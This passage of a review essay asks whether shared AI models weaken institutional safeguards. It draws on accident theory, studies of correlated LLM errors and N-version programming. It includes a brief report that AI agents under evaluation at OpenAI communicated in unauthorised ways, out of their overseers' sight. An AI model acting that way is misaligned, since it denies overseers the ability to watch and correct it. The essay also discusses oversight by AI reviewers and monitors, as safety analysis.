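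Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for two options. Over a long enough period, people who share all their information are more likely to misidentify the better option than people in separate groups, provided that everyone picks what looks best at the time. They also give reasons why this may matter less in practice. Large platforms deliberately experiment, and users with unusual tastes try things that others would not. In hiring, firms that fail to get the most sought-after candidate have to try someone else.

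Separate algorithms nevertheless beat an ordinary shared one in their simulations of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. An ensemble chose better candidates than either, and revealed about as much about who the best candidates were as separate algorithms did. Medicine is closer to the theorem than to these simulations, because any number of doctors can prescribe the same drug. The worry about exploration is therefore strongest in medicine, where the argument from fixed places doesn't apply.

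### Slow adoption and resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. They expect AI to spread slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adapt. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factories first had to rearrange their work around it.

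They had earlier compiled about fifty uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complex models can pass their tests and then fail in practice. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which didn't help it give an early warning.

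Monoculture can still develop when adoption of the newest models is slow. Bommasani and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of US employers already use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, and many buy them from the same few vendors. Time to adapt also helps little if nobody can tell what is going wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about what harm the algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act.

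Their main policy is resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. The policy includes early-warning systems, compulsory reports of harm, and protection for whistleblowers. They also recommend safety-engineering devices, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges adopted new circuit breakers after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

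They still warn against monoculture, because when many applications rely on one model, an attacker can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s did. They also imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. They propose spreading control among more companies and regulators, which would make shared errors less common.

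Their later work qualifies the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. That would include the gradual decline in the quality of court rulings that Corbo fears. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

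The 2026 essay takes cybersecurity as its model. Companies learned to cope with computer worms by paying people to report flaws, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage during that transition, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done too little to prepare for AI. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said he thinks the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, which AI systems that improve themselves might cause.

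### One owner, one repair

Cybersecurity also suggests that shared errors can be easier to correct than separate ones. If a thousand deployments share a defect in one model, the developer can correct it once for all of them, whereas a thousand employees who each misunderstand a rule in their own way have to be corrected individually, and new employees will bring new misunderstandings. Dana-Farber's reforms after the 1994 overdoses protected its own patients, but every other hospital had to change its own procedures.

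A shared defect should also be found sooner. Suppose it causes an error in 1 case out of 1,000, and staff notice and report 1 error in 100. An office with 1,000 cases a year makes one such error annually, so it would wait a century, on average, for its first report. If 1,000 such offices share the defect, they make 1,000 errors a year. The first report should reach the developer in about five weeks, after roughly 100 errors. If the repair takes another month, the defect will cause about 80 more.

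If each office instead has a different defect, equally common and equally hard to notice, each must wait for its own report. Together they will make about 100,000 errors before every office has had a report. On these assumptions, sharing the defect prevents the great majority of the harm, which seriously challenges the claim that institutions discover shared errors too late.

The calculation depends on the first report reaching someone who recognises the error as a defect in the model. A local manager may correct the one case and tell nobody. If the developer acts only after 20 reports, the offices will already have made about 2,000 errors. If staff never notice the error, repeating it across many cases does not help to get it fixed. The developer also needs a reason to act quickly, which liability may or may not provide.

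Repairs are not always as easy to distribute as the argument requires. If a recent update caused the defect, the developer may be able to restore the earlier version everywhere, but there is no safe version to go back to if the defect was there from the beginning. Some organisations also run their own copies of openly released models, which the developer cannot update. Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases because they encourage competition, but somebody has to repair each independent copy separately.

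Models from different companies can also make the same mistake, because they often learn from similar data. If one company corrects its model, the others will keep making the mistake until their own developers find it, and a hospital that uses a rival's model may never hear about the correction.

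## The case that organisational design decides the outcome

In the early 1980s, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines. The plane had three so that it could survive losing one, but the same maintenance staff had worked on them all and had left the oil seals, known as O-rings, off each one. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backup systems in aviation, also describes a rule that guards against this kind of mistake. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

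Supporters of the third position see shared AI errors in much the same way. People in institutions have always shared errors, because they use the same manuals and learn from the same teachers. They argue that whether such an error is quickly fixed or becomes a disaster depends on how the organisation arranges its work: who checks whom, how fast one step triggers the next, and who can call a halt. If two hospitals used the same faulty model, one could avoid almost all the harm because its work was better arranged.

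### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the bleakest theory of this kind after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, and the instrument readings were so confusing that the operators misjudged what was happening inside the reactor. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the operators' training had covered expected faults but not this combination.

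*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) explains Perrow's argument that accidents are "normal", meaning unavoidable, in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects the others, so the effects of an unexpected interaction can spread before anyone has worked out what is happening.

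The same AI model can be part of a loosely or a tightly coupled system. If it drafts benefit decisions that an officer reads the next morning, the officer has a chance to catch a mistake before it takes effect. If its decisions go straight to a payment system, the same mistake could stop payments to a thousand people within minutes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular AI deployment needs to describe how the deployment's parts interact, not just call AI "complex".

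Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic. He didn't think extra safeguards would make them safe, because safeguards add complexity too. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Downer imagines a very unreliable aeroplane that can fly on a single engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. Going from two engines to four cuts the chance that all of them fail from 1% to 0.01%, but it raises the chance of an explosion from 2.0% to 3.9%, so the four-engine plane is more dangerous. An AI reviewer with permission to change patients' records resembles one of these engines, since it can cause errors as well as catch them. A reviewer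 that can only raise an alarm adds much less danger.

Dulac and colleagues, writing as engineers, find Perrow persuasive about redundancy but too pessimistic overall. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling. For instance, air traffic controllers work in separate sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

### Organisations that seldom fail

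Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts began the research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and power grids, partly in response to Perrow. In Dietterich's summary, these organisations look for kinds of failure they haven't yet seen, and they keep a small group watching the whole operation at all times. Teams practise improvising, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt the work. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, but Dulac and colleagues point out that junior sailors can't order one.

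These organisations also seek several interpretations of any strange event. They hire people with unusual training and move staff between jobs, which makes it less likely that everyone shares the same blind spot. A hospital that replaced such staff with several copies of one model would lose that variety, even if it had as many reviewers as before.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that the research refutes Perrow. The organisations in it were fairly simple and loosely coupled by his definitions, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. They also doubt that such organisations put safety and performance first at the same time, and some evidence from the drug industry supports them on this. UT Austin's *Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (2016) describes research on 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After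 an error, companies applied for far fewer patents and put more effort into testing. Francisco Polidoro, one of the researchers, said that no company in the sample was equally good at two competing goals. An organisation that adopts AI mainly to save time may face the same trade-off when it decides how much checking to keep.

### Layers with the same hole

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Some holes are latent errors, which lie unnoticed until something exposes them. According to Downer, Reason thought that most serious human errors are latent, especially in systems with many backups, where a mistake may have no immediate effect.

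In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) object that the Swiss cheese model treats failure as random. This matters when checks share errors. Four independent checks that each miss 5% of errors will together miss 1 in 160,000. But if all four run on the same model, and 1% of errors are of a kind that model can't detect, at least 1 error in 100 will get through. A fifth check on the same model wouldn't lower that minimum.

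A check that uses different information might catch errors that a second check of the same information would miss. Downer describes aircraft that measure altitude by air pressure, radar and GPS, so that conditions that distort one reading may not distort the others. In a hospital, the equivalent might be to compare a dose with the patient's earlier prescriptions, rather than ask a second model to read the same note. Downer doubts that any two designs are ever fully independent, partly because engineers tend to share assumptions about what conditions are normal. Experiments with separately designed systems suggest that using different designs helps, though less than full independence would.

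### When safeguards backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, each of which also applies to many other kinds of safeguard.

A common cause can make a system and its backup fail together. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 went off course 39 seconds into its first flight and broke apart. Its guidance computer had shut down after producing a number too big for it to handle, and the identical backup had shut down for the same reason. Of these accidents, this one most resembles an AI model checking its own work.

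People may also take less care when they know that others will check, which Sagan called social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman's explanation is a guess, though. If the reviewers all relied on the same drawings, a common cause, such as an error in those drawings, would explain the failure just as well.

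Finally, a backup can encourage people to take bigger risks. NASA knew that hot gas was eroding the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster rockets, but each ring had a second one behind it. The night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, partly because they trusted the second ring. Both rings failed, and all seven astronauts died. A company might similarly give an AI agent riskier work because a second agent reviews it.

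These effects are plausible, but nobody knows how strong they are. To illustrate shirking, Sagan gave a lone guard a 75% chance of stopping an attack and assumed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's chance. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on that assumption. He tried versions in which each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85 or by 0.95. The chance that at least one guard succeeds is then:

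| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

With Sagan's numbers, adding a third guard does slight harm and adding a sixth makes the whole force useless, but with the mildest version, more guards always help over this range. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but simulations rest on assumptions too. Bunn suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks, and an organisation could test AI reviewers in much the same way by planting errors.

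### From reactors to AI models

Dietterich's 2018 paper was an early attempt to apply high-reliability research to AI. He argued that in dangerous work, people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where this is impossible. His example was face recognition. South Wales police used it at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms. A police force could cope with that error rate if staff checked every alarm, but an officer whose body camera raised a false alarm during an armed confrontation would have no time to check it.

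Dietterich recommended building AI systems from several different models, in case one of them has a critical flaw. He also wanted AI to monitor the human team for complacency or overconfidence, and to halt operations when it detects either. That proposal looks riskier if thousands of organisations use the same monitor, since one defect could stop them all or leave them all unprotected.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, from July 2026, focuses more on how AI affects the organisation around it. It argues that the gravest failure may be the gradual loss of people's ability to detect, contest and correct mistakes, rather than any single disastrous output. It uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements where a person signs off on the AI's work without the time, evidence or authority to disagree. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough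 checking, makes this worse. A high approval rate could mean either that the model is very good or that nobody is really reading its work, so the paper suggests measuring how many planted errors the reviewers catch. It is a perspective piece with no new data, so it can't show how common fictional oversight is.

In an October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it while stopping can still make a difference. Those people must also answer for failing to act. To show that it has control, an organisation should point to a name, a date, a number that outsiders can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. Otherwise it should admit that nobody has tested one.

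Their cases show why they want a test. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers over it, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. At OpenAI, engineers noticed in May 2026 that AI agents under evaluation were communicating in unauthorised ways. The company had some of the evidence by then, but nobody put it together, and the engineers understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

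This approach lets an organisation respond to a shared error even if the developer is slow to fix it. A hospital, for example, can decide by itself to stop using a model, but only if its staff still know how to work without it. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that governance theory doesn't prove their measures would work, and disclose that three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review.

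### Predicting before the failure

All these theories are much better at explaining accidents than at predicting them. Barkett and colleagues, who apply the *Challenger* story to AI companies, admit that the full evidence for their account exists only after a disaster. They chose three famous disasters, so their cases can't show how often organisations with the same habits avoid one. High-reliability research has the reverse problem, because Roberts identified high-reliability organisations by their good safety records.

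The same event can also support opposite conclusions. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Dulac and colleagues cite this as a sign that organisations may not stay highly reliable in combat, while Dietterich cites a report that the Navy responded by adopting high-reliability practices on ships of that type.

Earlier warnings are a poor guide too. Kroll and colleagues say that the hazards behind famous disasters were well known beforehand. But the shuttle programme had over 3,000 waivers (permissions to fly with an unresolved problem) for its roughly 4,000 most critical components. A list that long would have given little idea of which problem was about to cause a fatal accident.

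Barkett and colleagues offer one test that doesn't require a disaster. AI companies' safety policies should change when new safety findings appear if the companies are learning, and loosen when competitors act if they are drifting towards failure. But this tests the developers, and the third position is mostly about the organisations that use their models.

For those organisations, a shared model makes a better test possible. When the same defect reaches 500 hospitals, differences in the model can't explain why some suffer more than others. If shared errors simply overwhelm the safeguards, most hospitals should suffer about equally. If a quick central repair is what saves them, the harm should depend mainly on how fast the developer acts. The third position predicts large differences between hospitals, and it should be possible to say in advance which will do well:

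| Recorded when the hospital adopts the model | Prediction if a shared error arrives |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch most planted errors | Fewer wrong decisions reach patients |
| At least one check uses information the model did not supply | Staff discover the error sooner |
| Staff can halt the model quickly in a drill | The error affects fewer cases |
| Staff regularly do the work without the model | Care continues while the model is off |

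Suppose reviewers caught 80% of planted errors at one hospital and 20% at another, and the defect then produces 1,000 wrong doses at each. If the third position is right, about 200 wrong doses should reach patients at the first hospital and about 800 at the second. Similar actual figures at the two hospitals would count heavily against that position, even if someone later found an explanation.

Dietterich, Rosenbacke and colleagues, and the July 2026 paper all propose arrangements, but none of them reports a comparison like this. Such a comparison would also be easy to get wrong. Careful hospitals may give the model easier cases, which would make their arrangements look better than they are. Reviewers who are good at spotting invented errors may still miss the ones the model actually makes, so testers would do better to plant errors the model has made elsewhere.

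## Are AI errors more alike than human errors?

The argument that AI defeats the safeguards depends on models repeating one another's mistakes more often than people in the same jobs do. Researchers have measured many times how much models' mistakes overlap, but they have seldom given people the same test, so there is much less evidence about people.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

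Some of the largest measurements are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. The researchers took two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, picked out the questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
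| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated link.

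The random-picks column probably makes the models look more alike than they are, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong answers accounts for 75% of mistakes and the other two for 12.5% each. Two models with unrelated errors would still give the same wrong answer 59% of the time when both erred (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²), almost the Helm figure.

The researchers also had 20 models score 1,800 pairings of a CV and a job description. They scored 450 of these themselves and counted any difference between a model's score and their own as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. Part of that correlation could come from the researchers' own scores. If they scored a good CV too low, every model that scored it correctly would seem to err in the same direction.

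Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, dealt with a different problem, which is that accurate models agree a lot simply because both are usually right. Two unconnected models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions. An older measure corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

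If the two models in fact agreed on 91% of questions, they would score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to reflect how much probability each model gives each answer. They also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

Newer models seem to fit the pattern. In a test reported in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. They were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Five weaker models were right 66% of the time on the same items, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

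Strong models can have more correlated errors than weak ones and still share fewer errors overall. The formula for two checkers implies that two of the strong models would both be wrong on about 5% of items, and two of the weak ones on about 16%. But when one strong model is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 47% for the weak pair, so a second strong model catches a smaller fraction of the first one's mistakes.

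The trend isn't universal. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best performers on 62 tasks were a Claude model and a Gemini model, and their errors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. The errors of a cluster of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This is only one pair of models on a small set of tasks, but it suggests that two very good models can still have different weaknesses.

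### Copies of one model

Many deployments run on the same model, so the similarity of errors between copies of one model matters as much as the similarity between different models. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) gave four small models from different developers a series of questions, each with one true and one false answer. The error correlation was 0.679 between two runs of the same model and 0.396 between runs of different models. By the effective-number formula, ten agents on one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and ten agents with the cross-model correlation are equivalent to about 2.2.

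They also built prediction markets, in which agents bet on the answers and the price serves as the group's forecast. A market of ten copies of one model was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%). Raising the number of copies to 40 didn't help.

Copies of a model can give different answers because the model generates words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a low temperature, the correlation between copies was 0.85, and at a higher one it fell to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy.

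Training also affects the correlation between copies of a model. Late in training, developers commonly use preference optimisation to make a model favour the kind of answer that people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. In a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the correlation between copies rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%.

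These correlations may be higher than institutions would see. Most of the models were small, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. All the copies received the same questions, whereas a hospital and a bank give their copies different instructions and records. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44.

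### When hard questions look like shared errors

Two models can seem connected just because some questions are harder than others. Imagine a test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Two unconnected models each get 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones wrong:

| | Questions | Wrong answers per model | Both models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |
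| All | 100 | 20 | 8 |

Each model is wrong on 20% of the test. Ignoring difficulty, we would expect both to be wrong on 20% of 20%, or 4 questions, but both are wrong on 8. The correlation between their errors is (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.25, but it is zero within the easy questions and within the hard ones.

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that this undermines much of the evidence, including that in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Garg co-wrote. They reanalysed the same two leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assigns each question a difficulty and each model an ability, and uses them to predict how likely the model is to be right. They then looked for agreement beyond what those predictions implied. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed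 slightly less than unconnected models would.

Jo and colleagues' method infers which questions are hard from the models' failures, because nobody knows this in advance. If every model has the same blind spot, the method will treat it as a set of hard questions and find no correlation. Their own analysis demonstrates this weakness. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the errors looked uncorrelated, but a correlation between those models emerged as they added models from other companies.

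Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can make any pattern of errors look independent. Statistics alone can't settle how much monoculture there is, because somebody has to decide which kinds of difficulty count as ordinary. The models on Hugging Face, which come from a wider range of developers, fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at. The researchers conclude that some of the monoculture on Hugging Face is real.

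The format of a test can also mislead. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, from which a hospital could learn nothing about wrong doses. The pattern also depended on one small model.

The measured correlation between AI errors can depend heavily on the baseline. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Across all questions, the error correlation was 0.906 between two answers from the same model and 0.591 between answers from different models. But when they measured each answer against that model's typical error on the same question, the correlation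 between answers from the same model was close to zero.

The near-zero figure means that one copy's random slips do not help predict another's. The 0.906 figure is more useful to an organisation that wants a second opinion. Averaging the answers of thirty copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, because the copies kept making the same typical error. Similarly, in the test with 20 hard questions, the second model repeats 40% of the first one's mistakes. These shared mistakes matter even if they occur because the questions are hard, since a wrong dose is just as bad for a patient whose case was difficult.

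Difficulty does matter when the alternative to AI is a person. Replacing human staff with AI loses little if the models fail together on cases that people also find hard, because the staff would probably have failed on those cases too. But if the models fail together on cases that people find easy, the switch removes a safeguard. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation between strong models, but it measured difficulty by the failures of weaker models. Measuring it by human failures would be more informative.

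### People on the same test

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish which lesions were cancerous. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and this tendency was stronger in the dermatologists than in the models.

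However, the models' shared failures varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, both models failed 8.2 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent, and on the lightest skin 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' overlap in errors didn't vary significantly with skin tone. A hospital's models could therefore make errors that are less correlated than its doctors' errors overall and still expose one group of patients to more shared errors.

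Hard cases explained part of the overlap. On lesions that both dermatologists got right, the two models' errors looked independent. Toups and colleagues, though, separately tested three commercial systems that read facial expressions. All three sometimes failed on images that nearly all human labellers agreed about, so some images that are easy for people are evidently hard for AI.

Two dermatologists are too few to represent the profession, and the models are older than today's general-purpose systems. Still, the result contradicts the simple claim that people err independently.

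More recent comparisons give mixed results, and most measure agreement rather than error. In *M-GATE* (2026), which covers language tasks, models' ratings correlated with one another at about 0.83, compared with 0.71 for people's ratings. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) measures the share of labels that two coders had in common when labelling messages. Pairs of people averaged about 0.52, while pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.68. In both studies, some of the agreement may have been on correct answers.

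In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate primary school maths lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with trained human raters. Combining their ratings made the results worse, because even when the models all agreed, they were poor at predicting which classes would learn most. But the human raters had watched videos of the lessons and the models had only transcripts, so some of the models' agreement may have come from missing the same information.

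The most striking but least reliable contrast comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research by Mannes and colleagues.

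Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and this makes forecasters look alike. Two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors, because both are 0.5 too low when the answer is yes and 0.5 too high when it is no. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions and calculate both correlations the same way.

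### Scatter and shared bias

Studies show that professionals can differ widely in their judgments of the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors call this unwanted variation "noise". *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, describes a test that two of them ran at an insurance company. The median difference was 55% between underwriters pricing identical policies and 43% between claims adjusters deciding what to pay on identical claims. When the authors asked 828 executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

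In a talk quoted by the Conversable Economist in *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman explained the calculation, which divides the gap between two randomly chosen underwriters' prices by the average of those prices. If one asks $8,000 and the other $14,000, the $6,000 gap is 55% of the $11,000 average.

Specialists in other fields disagree at least as much. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the danger of various diseases to the sihek, a rare bird, after its release into the wild. Their best guesses differed by an average of 94% to 151%, depending on the disease, and discussion did little to narrow the differences. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* reviews research on medical judgment, including both disagreement between people and one person's inconsistency over time.

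Even careful, consistent people can produce noise. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* points out that two judges who each apply a fixed rule will disagree if their rules differ. Similarly, two courts that used different AI models could treat the same defendant differently, even if each model was consistent.

Large disagreements prove that people don't all make the same error, but not that their errors are independent, because a group's answers can vary widely and still err in the same direction. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman gave the example of a group of people guessing how long it will take to renovate a kitchen. If they guess 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 weeks and the work takes 12, the scatter is noise, and the average shortfall of 5 weeks is bias. Averaging more people's guesses would even out the noise but leave the bias.

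An organisation that replaces its staff with one consistent model removes most of the random variation in its decisions but takes on the model's bias. This can make the typical error smaller but the total error larger. Suppose an insurer's underwriters charge $5 too little on average, with a standard deviation of $20, while a model charges exactly $10 too little every time. The typical error on a policy is about $21 for the underwriters (√(5² + 20²)) and $10 for the model. But over 1,000 policies, the random part of the underwriters' errors largely cancels out, so they undercharge by about $5,000 in total, while the model undercharges by $10,000.

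AI models can share a strong bias toward one answer. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of things like damaged goods from AI-generated ones. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators. Even if no two models caught the same fake, all four would have missed about 76% of them. People did no better than guessing on those images, but guesses tend to be split between "real" and "fake".

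Models may also have picked up some of their biases from people. When people estimate magnitudes, they tend to overestimate the small ones in a range and underestimate the large ones, and all 15 of Fortuna and Bertalanič's models did the same. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that in 15 of 22 comparisons, one small model's answers to everyday reasoning problems matched individual people's answers about as closely as people's answers matched one another. Spiro's models tended to err on the same topics as human forecasters had before ChatGPT came out, though Spiro could compare only five topics.

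When most people already share a bias with AI models, using AI may make that error more uniform, because the few people who would have judged differently no longer make the decision.

### How many suppliers there are

How often organisations share errors also depends on whose models they use. Finance has some of the better figures. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, a financial regulator. The survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and three quarters of them already used AI. Outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022. The top three model providers accounted for 44% of all the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named.

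Those shares count how often firms named a supplier, so they don't show how much work each supplier's models did. Newer evidence is less exact but also suggests that supply is concentrated. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June workshop on concentration that drew on a survey of its leaders' professional contacts. The workshop found that supply was concentrated particularly in models and computing power, with few alternatives.

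A combined share of 44% for three companies still leaves variety among suppliers. If the three had equal shares, two entries picked at random from the firms' lists would name the same one of them only about 6% of the time. But different models also share errors. With Begin and colleagues' correlations of 0.679 within a model and 0.396 between models, the average correlation across such pairs would be about 0.41, and it would still be about 0.40 if no two firms shared a supplier.

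Based on those figures, adding suppliers would do little to prevent shared wrong answers unless the new models made different mistakes. It would do much more to limit the damage from a faulty update, which reaches only the customers of the company that issued it.

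## Can AI systems catch one another's errors?

An organisation that doubts one model's answer can ask a second model, or take a vote among several. Software engineers proposed a similar method, N-version programming, in the 1970s. Several teams write the same program separately, every version runs on each input, and the majority answer wins. Like other kinds of redundancy, the method works only if the versions tend to fail on different inputs.

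*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first large test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 trial cases, and the researchers then ran each one on a million more.

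Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If failures had been independent, that would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others overlooked one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Students at both universities made the same kinds of mistake, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused them.

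Their result became a standard argument against relying on N-version programming, although voting did reduce failures. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a vote of three programs failed on about 40 tests in a million on average. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the vote would have failed on about one if their failures had been independent. Voting removed roughly 94% of the failures but left far more than the theory predicted. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs also found that failures were not independent, but a vote of three again failed much less often than a single program.

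### Why separate authors fail together

David Eckhardt of NASA and Larry Lee explained in 1985 how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, which can also make unconnected AI models look alike on a test.

Suppose a system receives only two inputs, equally often. No program fails on the first, and each has an independent 20% chance of failing on the second. Each program then fails 10% of the time overall. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together 1% of the time, but they actually fail together 2% of the time (half of 20% × 20%).

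In general, the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

m² + v

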